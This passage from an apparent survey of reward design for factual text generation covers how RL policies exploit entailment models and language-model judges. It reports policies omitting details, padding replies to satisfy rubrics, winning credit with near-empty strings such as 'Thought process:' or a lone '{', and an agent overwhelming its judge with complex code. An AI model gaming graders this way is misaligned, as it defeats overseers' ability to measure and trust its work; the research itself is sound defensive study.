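Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the entailment verdict on a summary flipped during training, usually from rejected to accepted. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, in 13 it had replaced a detail with something vaguer, and in 16 it had changed the main claim. In a summary about astronauts, for example, "landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth". In another summary, the policy still mentioned the arrest of two people but dropped "on suspicion of manslaughter". The dead boy's age also changed from three to four in that summary, so at least one version was wrong.

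The reward encourages omission even if the entailment model is perfect, because a text that entails a claim also entails any weaker version of it. Summaries got shorter as α fell. They also got shorter at higher sampling temperatures, which make the policy's choices more random. The two policies in the table differ in both settings, so the difference in length isn't due to the penalty alone.

People preferred the shorter summaries, probably largely because of the data. The XSum references had taught the models to add unsupported details, so removing those details improved the summaries. On Reddit posts, where the supervised model's summaries already passed the entailment check 94% of the time, the reward raised this to 99% and shortened the summaries by only about one token. Shortening a long reply could remove many more true and useful details than shortening a one-sentence summary.

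With α at 0.2, a model with 220 million parameters wrote summaries half as long as the references, while summaries from models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters barely changed in length. Roit and colleagues suggest that larger policies may be better at satisfying two objectives at once, or that a larger starting model may give a lower probability to an uninformative summary, which makes the KL penalty more useful. In either case, a trial run with a small model may overestimate how much a large one would omit.

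### Word overlap and trigger words

Entailment models also make errors that a policy can exploit. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that the models of the time relied on shortcuts. They looked at pairs in MNLI, a standard training set, where the premise contained every word of the hypothesis. The premise implied the hypothesis in 2,158 of these pairs and didn't in only 261, so a model could do well by treating word overlap as entailment.

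The HANS test set has 30,000 pairs, and the shortcut of accepting any hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise gives the right answer for half of them. BERT, one of the best models of the day, scored 84% on MNLI. On the HANS pairs where the premise did imply the hypothesis, it scored between 95% and 99%. On the other half, where guessing would have scored 50%, it scored 16% when the hypothesis rearranged words from the premise, 4% when it copied a run of consecutive words and 16% when it copied a complete clause. BERT accepted practically every pair like "The doctor was paid by the actor" (premise) and "The doctor paid the actor" (hypothesis). A summariser could earn a high reward from such a model by rearranging the article's words into false statements.

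Adding HANS-style pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on HANS to nearly 100%. But when McCoy and colleagues left certain sentence patterns out of the added data, BERT's accuracy on those patterns ranged from 0% to 100%. A developer who retrains a scorer on known exploits can't assume it will resist similar ones.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for single words that would change a model's label for almost any pair. Putting "nobody" at the start of the hypothesis cut accuracy on entailment pairs from about 90% to 0.5% or less in three models. One of the models labelled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions.

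This matters less when the model is used as a reward, because a policy gains nothing by making good outputs score badly. It would gain from making contradictions score as entailments, but the attack was much weaker at that. The five best triggers lowered accuracy on contradiction pairs by an average of 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. The more likely harm is that a policy rewarded by one of these models would learn to avoid "nobody" and "never", even when the source supports them.

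Triggers can be fluent phrases. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, added grammar and fluency filters to the search and attacked a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Phrases such as "wondrously radiant vitality" cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 89% to 12%, and retraining on the triggers raised it to only 48%. The phrases are strongly positive, so this failure is milder than the one caused by "nobody".

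The entailment models in the 2019 experiments are obsolete. The one that Roit and colleagues used was about 100 times the size of BERT and was trained on examples that people wrote to fool earlier models. Its main known error was accepting plausible additions, not scrambled sentences as the 2019 models did.

### Entailment alongside a second reward

Using entailment as a veto avoids much of the incentive to say less. Pasunuru and Bansal (2017), in *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, started with CIDEr as the reward. This overlap measure gave a high score to "a man and a whale are swimming in a pool" when the reference had a woman in place of the whale. The entailment probability for the same caption was 0.02, so they subtracted a penalty from CIDEr whenever entailment was low:

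$$r = \begin{cases} \text{CIDEr} - \lambda & \text{if } P(\text{entailment}) < 0.33 \\ \text{CIDEr} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They set λ to roughly the average CIDEr score before reinforcement learning. Once a caption passes the threshold, making it vaguer doesn't improve its entailment reward and probably reduces its word overlap. In 250 comparisons, people found the corrected reward's caption more relevant in 18.4%, found the plain CIDEr reward's caption more relevant in 11.6%, and saw no difference in the other 70%.

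For news summaries, the same researchers made entailment a reward in its own right. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018), they found that very short sentences got misleadingly high scores, so they multiplied the entailment probability by a length ratio:

$$r = P(\text{entailment}) \times \frac{\text{tokens in the summary}}{\text{tokens in the reference}}$$

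The formula has no upper limit on length. A summary twice as long as the reference with an entailment probability of 0.5 earns as much as one the same length as the reference with a probability of 1, so the correction rewards padding instead of brevity. Alternating the entailment reward with a ROUGE-L reward should limit this, because padding lowers ROUGE-L's precision. The combination scored 37.13 on ROUGE-L, compared with 36.66 for the ROUGE-L reward alone and 36.44 for the entailment reward alone.

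Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, call their version MOCHa. For an image caption, the reward is

$$r = \alpha\,(1 - 2p) + (1-\alpha)\,s - \beta\,\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}$$

where p is the probability that the caption contradicts the reference captions, s is a rescaled BERTScore and the last term is a KL penalty. The first part penalises only contradiction, so a vague caption can get nearly full marks for it. BERTScore supplies the pressure to include detail.

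Ben-Kish and colleagues found that captions lost detail when they rewarded only the absence of contradiction, and named as many objects that weren't in the image as before when they rewarded only BERTScore. Weighting the two equally avoided both problems, but the improvement was small. For the captioning model BLIP, the share of named objects that weren't in the image fell from 19.2% to 18.3%, and CIDEr rose from 138.4 to 139.6. For the newer BLIP-2, the share fell from 17.0% to 16.6% and CIDEr didn't change.

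### Checking one claim at a time

A single verdict is too coarse for a long reply, so more recent rewards score each part separately. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), a language model checks whether the evidence entails each sentence of the policy's reasoning, and the reward adds the average verdict to a score for the final answer.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a language model to split each reply into claims, searched the web for evidence on each one and had the model decide whether the evidence supported it. The obvious score is precision, the share of claims with support, but one safe claim is enough for perfect precision. With F supported claims out of T, their reward was

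$$r = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\,\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers the reply}]$$

The second term rewards detail. The third adds μ if a judge prefers the reply to one from the original model, before training. The table gives averages over six test sets. A different, stronger judge measured how often the trained model's reply beat the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per reply | Win rate |
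|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Under the precision reward, this policy drifted off the subject rather than saying less. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" identified him as an immigration attorney, said it had no details, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The 1 in the denominator probably helped keep answers from shrinking, because one supported claim out of one earns 0.5, while ten out of ten earn 0.91.

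Adding the detail reward made the problem worse. Precision and detail were both high, but the win rate fell to 36.9%, so a developer who looked only at the two factuality measures would have chosen the worst policy in the table. Adding the relevance reward corrected this, but the drift returned when λ rose to 0.1.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues published a less favourable test in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026). They retrained one 8-billion-parameter model with five factuality methods, including Chen and colleagues' reward, and compared the results on the same questions. None of the methods substantially improved on the original model. Chen and colleagues' reward came closest, with a small gain on biographies, but Amatya and colleagues trained with it for only a tenth of the steps Chen and colleagues used.

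Two of the other methods can train a policy to make far fewer claims or refuse to answer. FAITH, which trains on questions with short answers, cut the average biography from 27.6 claims to 0.6. Its precision was the highest of any model at 37.4%, up from 35.1% before training. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If p is the chance of being right, the average reward for answering is 3p − 1, so declining has the higher reward whenever p is below two thirds. Amatya and colleagues' runs collapsed into refusals when they used the published code's learning rate or skipped an initial supervised stage.

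They also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from the policy trained on Chen and colleagues' reward, and showed that the reward rose with the number of such claims. They call this reward hacking. But the rate was between 36% and 46% for every method that answered at length, so the evidence is stronger that the reward failed to discourage irrelevant claims than that it caused the policy to make them.

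### What a coverage reward fixes

The same problem occurs in image captioning. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) warns that a policy can lower its share of wrongly named objects by naming fewer objects. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), rewards based on one overall score rose quickly while the captions became much shorter. Rewards based on a claim-by-claim comparison with a reference kept the captions longer and left few facts missing.

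A coverage reward gives a higher score for including content, which discourages a model from leaving things out. It needs a standard for what the output should include, and each available standard has a weakness. A reward based on a reference text misses whatever the reference omits. Counting supported claims requires no reference, but it also rewards irrelevant claims. *SARGO* (2026) uses the starting model's caption as the standard, with a square-root penalty for lost coverage and a linear reward for added coverage. If both have the same weight, a 9% loss in coverage lowers the reward by 0.3, while a 9% gain raises it by 0.09. This helps preserve what the model could already describe but does little to encourage it to describe more.

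Rewarding coverage can also produce text that says too much. *CCCaption* (2026) lists overly long descriptions and severe hallucinations among the side effects of reinforcement learning for captions, and rewards completeness and correctness together.

None of this helps when the output is the premise, as it is for a written principle. The easy exploit is then to add a sentence that entails the hypothesis, which works as well in a detailed, relevant reply as in a short one. The developer could also reject any reply in which a sentence contradicts the hypothesis. This would catch "The evidence is not uncertain", but it might miss "Vitamin D tablets prevent colds, so take one every day." That sentence doesn't strictly contradict the claim that the evidence is uncertain, because a treatment can work before anyone has shown that it does. The reply is more confident than the evidence allows, and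 none of the three labels covers that fault.

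## Scoring with a language-model judge

A developer can ask a language-model judge whether a reply is more confident than the evidence allows. An entailment model has no label for that fault, which can occur without the reply contradicting the evidence. The developer can also give the judge the principle as written, including the condition that a reply should express doubt only *when* the evidence is uncertain. A competent judge should therefore pass the complying reply about vitamin D and fail the other three, which neither embedding similarity nor entailment does reliably. But the judge's prompt contains text that the policy wrote, and training rewards whatever text gets a favourable verdict.

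### Comparing replies or grading them

A judge can compare two replies or grade one at a time. A comparison always has a winner, even if both replies are bad, as the repeating and announcing replies are. Comparisons also don't directly give GRPO the separate number it needs for each reply. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 would take 120 judgements, while grading each reply on its own takes 16.

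Grades use a fixed scale, but it is often coarse. If a judge gives all 16 replies 7 out of 10, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A rubric with several weighted criteria has more possible totals, so ties should be rarer.

### Distilling comparisons into a preference model

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used comparisons to train an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful replies, then fine-tuned an assistant on the rewritten replies. This assistant then wrote two replies to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

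A second model, the feedback model, saw each pair of replies with one of 16 principles, drawn at random. One principle asked which reply a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The feedback model had to answer A or B, and the researchers rescaled its probabilities for the two letters so that they summed to one:

$$p_A = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})}$$

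They used these probabilities as labels to train a reward model, called a preference model. Training brings its Bradley–Terry probability, σ(r_A − r_B), close to p_A. The training data also included 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then used only the preference model's scores, so the written principles influenced the policy indirectly.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison is probably biased towards the new method, because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer replies that explained an objection over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had often rewarded evasion.

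With too much training, the assistant became overly harsh about harmful requests or added stock reassurance to most of its replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it correctly said no, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The preference model probably learned to reward warmth everywhere because warmth had helped replies slightly in many comparisons. Vague guesses in the Kaggle contest similarly scored well against almost any prompt.

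Bai and colleagues describe several remedies. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or exaggerated replies, and found that drawing from 16 principles made the preference model more robust than using one. They also got much better results using the feedback model's probabilities than using labels of 0 or 1.

Those probabilities became less useful when the feedback model reasoned step by step before answering, because it usually committed to one option and gave probabilities near 0 or 1. The researchers limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a probability of 0.98 corresponds to a score gap of 3.9, and 0.6 to a gap of only 0.4. The limit preserves the direction of each judgement but discards most of its strength. Without it, the policy learned to write more extreme replies. The researchers assessed these remedies mostly by reading samples,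 so the size of each effect is unknown.

### Grading replies against a rubric

A live judge scores the policy's outputs directly during training, without a preference model. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt for the live judge. Besides essential, important and optional criteria, each rubric could include pitfalls, which are common mistakes. They worded each pitfall positively, as something the reply avoids, and gave it a weight of 0.9.

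Other rubrics describe a fault directly and give it a negative weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that covers both kinds:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here w is a criterion's weight, and g is 1 if the judge labels the criterion true and 0 otherwise. A reply earns credit for each desired property it has and each listed fault it avoids.

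One of Gunjal and colleagues' prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis over the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 mEq (a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 mEq because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The table applies a shortened version of their rubric to two invented replies. The safe reply recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger but shows no calculation. The full-dose reply repeats the patient's results, calls the acidosis severe, calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it.

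| Criterion | Weight | Safe reply | Full dose, strict judge | Full dose, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation and then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
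| Says the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast (pitfall) | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | **0.49** | **0.32** | **0.51** |

The safe reply scores (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 5.3, or 0.49. A strict judge scores the full-dose reply well below that. A lenient judge credits the full-dose reply for the calculation even though it omits the lower dose, and for calling the acidosis severe even though it doesn't advise caution. These two small mistakes raise the score of a reply recommending five times the reference dose above that of the safe one.

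In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, rubrics written for each prompt worked better than a fixed list of four general criteria, such as concision and correctness, because the list missed what each question required. On HealthBench, a policy trained on the judge's unaided ratings scored 23.9%, while one trained with rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0%. Rubrics written by physicians gave 34.8%, and rubrics that a model derived from reference answers gave 35.9%.

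The rubric writer's medical knowledge can't explain the whole improvement. Even when the small model Qwen-7B-Instruct wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the policy scored 31.9%. Splitting quality into separate questions seems to help by itself, although HealthBench also grades by rubric. The exact weights mattered less. In a separate comparison, removing the category labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged.

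Rubrics are also useful when an answer is easy to check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right.

A live judge requires more language-model calls than a distilled one. Marking every criterion separately takes about 2.4 million calls for one pass over the 20,000 medical prompts, while Bai and colleagues needed 182,831 comparisons in total. Marking a whole rubric in one call reduces this to about 320,000 calls. But with a live judge, the developer can change a criterion without training a new preference model, and can see which criteria contributed to a reply's score.

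### How judge errors grow during training

Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens when a policy trains against a judge that makes mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The runs differed only in the prompts and the judge, which was either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong).

A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) provided the reference evaluation, and its scores never affected training. Because the panel and the training judge scored the same replies against the same rubrics, any gap between their rewards came from how the models applied the criteria.

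The researchers measured the gap with an exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they looked at 300 test prompts and found the criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel models rejected, weighted by importance:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

N is 1 for a newly credited criterion, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and the whole panel rejects the one weighted 0.7, the rate is 0.7 / 2.0, or 35%.

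The table compares these rates with each judge's accuracy on replies from the untrained policy. Wrong credits are reported as a share of all criteria, so they understate how often a judge accepts a criterion that a reply fails.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel majority | Wrong credits before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
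| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Training against the weak judge improved the policy at first. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then levelled off and slipped to 0.360 by step 450, while the weak judge's reward kept rising. Part of the increase in the exploitation rate may reflect this slowdown, because false credits make up a larger share of new credits once real improvements run out. But the number of wrongly credited criteria also grew.

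Results were similar on HealthBench, which used different rubrics and a different grader. The policy trained against the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7%. (The paper reports that it lost a quarter of its gain, but these scores give about a fifth.) The policy trained against the strong judge reached 31.9% and finished at 31.6%. Larger policies (14 and 32 billion parameters) also exploited the weak judge. Their exploitation rates started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, as the smaller policy's had.

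The result depends on how reliable the panel is. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all five models with medical and science experts using macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, the strong judge about 80, and the weak judge 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong judge therefore matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of its apparent errors may be mistakes by the panel.

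That doubt matters less for the weak judge, whose exploitation rate was far higher and kept rising. Measured against the experts' marks, the weak judge scored only four to six points below the strong one, which gave little indication of how differently training would go. However, each setting had only one training run, and the experts marked replies from GPT-4 models, which hadn't learned to exploit a judge. The three panel models may also share mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites a finding that nine leading judges together provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

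### What the judges wrongly credited

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 explained each one in a sentence that left out the subject matter, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into types. The examples in this table are invented to fit those types.

| Type of failure | Share | Criterion | Reply that wrongly earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion accepted | 36.0% | "Says that trials disagree and that any benefit is small" | "Trials of vitamin D disagree." |
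| Unstated content credited | 34.6% | "Says that the evidence is uncertain" | "Ask your doctor before taking vitamin D." |
| Loose topical matching | 29.4% | "Says that some trials found no benefit" | "Researchers have run many trials of vitamin D for colds." |

In the first type, the judge usually credited a reply that met only one of two required conditions. In the second, it inferred a claim that the reply never made, or accepted a claim without the required explanation. In the third, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic instead of the specific claim.

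The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and barely changed between subjects or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect basic limitations of checking replies against rubrics, not the weaknesses of a particular model. On this view, a stronger judge reduces the reward gained from each exploit but eliminates none. A developer could also use a cheap judge's mistakes to find criteria that a stronger judge is likely to misapply.

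The evidence suggests a general limitation but is incomplete. Both training judges came from OpenAI and used the same grading prompt, and GPT-5.4 described every error, which could make the failures look more alike than they were. Judges from other companies might fail in different proportions.

Better instructions may not help much. The grading prompt already told the judges to credit a criterion only if the reply met all of its parts, yet their most common error was giving credit when only some parts were met. Grading each criterion in a separate call changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points. Wahi (2026) reports in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that, over six rounds, rewriting a code-quality judge's rubric soon stopped helping, and that the only reliable gain came from fixing the order of the judge's output.

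Splitting compound criteria when writing the rubric seems more promising, because a judge then can't pass a criterion when the output meets only one of its parts. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this. Splitting wouldn't help with faults that no criterion mentions, which even a perfect judge would not penalize.

### Near-empty answers

Some judges accept replies that contain no reasoning or answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received a question, a reference answer and the policy's reply, and judged whether the reply was correct. It kept accepting the policy's replies even after they had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted only of openers such as "Thought process:".

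The researchers then tested ten such replies on five sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and general reasoning. The replies included a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution". The table gives the false-positive rates.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
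| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B could be fooled even though it agreed closely with human judgements on normal replies, scoring 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Among the Qwen2.5 models that judged normal replies well, the larger ones, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, were easier to fool than the smaller ones, with 7 billion and 14 billion.

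Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts had mixed effects. The average false-positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Removing the question from the prompt worked much better in mathematics, cutting the larger model's rate on one test set from 78.7% to 2.8%. Perhaps a judge that sees the question tends to fill in the missing solution. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one test set but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on another. Few written principles can be judged without the question. For example, a judge needs to know the question to tell whether a reply should express doubt.

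The researchers trained their own judge, Master-RM-7B, on 160,000 labelled examples and 20,000 opening sentences from model solutions, with every opening sentence labelled as wrong. An earlier judge trained on only the 160,000 examples had an average false-positive rate of just 1.1%, so most of the protection came from training a model specifically to check answers. Adding the opening sentences mainly reduced the worst-case false-positive rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%.

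### Why an error that a policy can trigger is worse

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the rate. Let ρ⁺ be the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ the share of good outputs that the checker rejects. If the errors are random, the average reward is 1 − ρ⁻ for a good output and ρ⁺ for a bad one, a difference of

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

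With ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, J is 0.7. Good outputs still earn more on average, so training is slower but moves in the right direction. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a policy trained with reversed rewards on 40% of questions scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed.

When an error is tied to particular text, however, the policy can learn to write that text every time. In another experiment in the review, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

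A lone opening bracket, "{", can work in the same way. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that policies discovered empty symbols and gibberish as exploits on their own during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested later judges on 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted the bracket as correct on 84.7% of them. The study's starting policy solved about 17% of the hard problems, so with this judge a bracket would earn roughly five times as much reward as an honest attempt.

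Another 2026 model from the same company, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and "True" on 0.4%, and it never accepted the other 12 test strings. Newer judges can therefore be much safer, but a developer can't assume that a judge is safe because it is recent. A policy also won't necessarily exploit a judge's flaw, since it must first write the text that triggers the flaw by chance.

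Bare claims of success also worked on some judges. On 61% of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct accepted a sentence that gave no answer but said "advanced algorithms" had shown the answer to be correct. This is the closest evidence on the announcing reply, but the judge was small and was checking mathematics.

All these judges had a reference answer to compare with the reply. A judge applying a written principle usually has none, so we can only infer that the results apply to it. Under some principles, a judge is right to reward an empty reply. If a rubric gives credit for avoiding misinformation, an empty reply deserves that credit, and the developer needs another criterion that requires an answer.

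### Hardened judges and the code around them

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tested whether retraining a judge prevents collapse. They trained policies on mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B as the judge, using ten random seeds per setting. With the ordinary judge, five of ten runs collapsed on the MATH dataset and three of ten on the easier GSM8K. They then fine-tuned the judge on correct answers, realistic wrong answers and short strings that had fooled language models. None of the 20 runs with the fine-tuned judge collapsed.

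Half of the runs with the vulnerable judge on MATH didn't collapse, so a single successful run doesn't show that a judge is safe. Even 20 successful runs don't prove it, because if each run had a 10% chance of collapsing, all 20 would still succeed about 12% of the time.

In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned during training to put increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the judge and produced false positives. Adding a general check on the style of the agent's output stopped this exploit.

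The code that reads the judge's verdict can also fail. Wahi describes a system in which one language model rewrote the rubric another used to rate code from 1 to 5. The first model replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge responded with prose without ratings. The program reading the responses then recorded a default rating of 3 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder.

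Here the system was optimising the judge's instructions, but a policy could exploit the same default. If an unreadable verdict gets a middling score, the policy can raise the reward for a bad reply by making the verdict unreadable. Giving such verdicts the lowest possible reward removes that incentive, and logging them lets the developer see when the policy starts causing them.

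## When the written criteria leave something out

A judge that applies a rubric without mistakes can still prefer the worse of two replies if the rubric doesn't mention what is wrong with it. A stronger judge helps when the training judge misapplies the rubric, but much less when the rubric is incomplete, because it applies the same incomplete rubric more faithfully.

### The same replies with and without the rubric

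Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical run that used their strong judge, where judge errors were rarest. They had the untrained model and the trained policy answer the same 500 prompts, then showed the answers to the three models they had used as reference judges. These judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they were not.

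The judges without the rubric also rated each reply from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The overall rating fell less after training with the strong judge than with the weak one. It fell by 0.95 points rather than 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 rather than 1.65 in science. But in all four runs, the judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

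These judges did have written standards. Their prompt included a rule that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate reply. The factual correctness score also depended on the number of false claims, with one or two earning a 5 and five or more earning a 1. A reply three times as long would therefore score lower even if the same share of its claims were false. That may be the right standard for medical advice, but it means the 78.4% depends partly on the prompt. No people rated the replies, but the direction of the result is still believable because all three models agreed on it and conciseness dropped so much.

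### How a rubric rewards padding

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is the kind of criteria in rubrics. They used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that ask for something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight. Almost half of the total weight was on specific statements the reply should make, and the rest of this group covered lists, topics, disclaimers and style. Criteria that check for errors or forbid something carried only 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every way an answer might be misleading, bloated or overconfident.

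During training, the share of presence criteria that replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a policy can add with one stock sentence, had the largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average reply grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

An invented rubric for the vitamin D question shows how this works. The padded reply starts with the complying reply and adds the recommended daily amount, a list of foods, advice to ask a doctor and a paragraph on immunity. It also falsely claims that vitamin D is safe at any dose. The judge marks each criterion in the rubric correctly.

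| Criterion | Weight | Complying reply | Padded reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that trials disagree | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Says that any benefit is probably small | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains how vitamin D affects immunity | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives the recommended daily amount | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Names three foods that contain vitamin D | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Advises asking a doctor | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Contains no false statements | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
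| **Reward** | 4.0 in total | **0.50** | **0.93** |

The complying reply would win only if the last criterion had a weight above 2.0, twice that of the most important criterion. The last criterion also penalises only the first false statement in a reply, so the policy can then add more without further penalty.

The arithmetic shows that such a rubric rewards padding, but the evidence that this made the trained policy's replies worse is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues compared replies to the same prompt at eight points in training. Replies that met more presence criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but not to have a higher *share* of false claims (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more false claims mostly because it made more claims overall.

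Comparing replies to the same prompt controls for differences between prompts, but not for trends that affect every prompt. Length, the number of claims and presence scores all rose during training, so they would correlate even if something else drove all three. To establish the cause, someone would have to train policies on rubrics that differ only in their balance of criteria.

Results on HealthBench also don't show whether a more balanced rubric trains a better policy. Its rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to absence criteria, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 on its prompts, but this was the same policy, trained on the original rubrics.

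### Rubrics that demand false certainty

A rubric can also ask for something that an honest reply shouldn't contain. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether rubrics written by language models reward unsupported conclusions, so it is especially relevant to the vitamin D principle. Each of its 169 main tasks pairs a few documents with a question that calls for a conclusion they can't support. An honest answer has to acknowledge that the documents don't support the conclusion. Each task also has a certificate listing what an honest answer may and may not claim.

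For each task, a language model writes a rubric from the question and documents, without seeing the certificate. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score this answer and an honest one prepared in advance. Claude Opus 5 then checks the attacker's answer against the certificate. With J as the judge's score, a* as the attacker's answer and a₀ as the honest one, the rubric counts as exploited if

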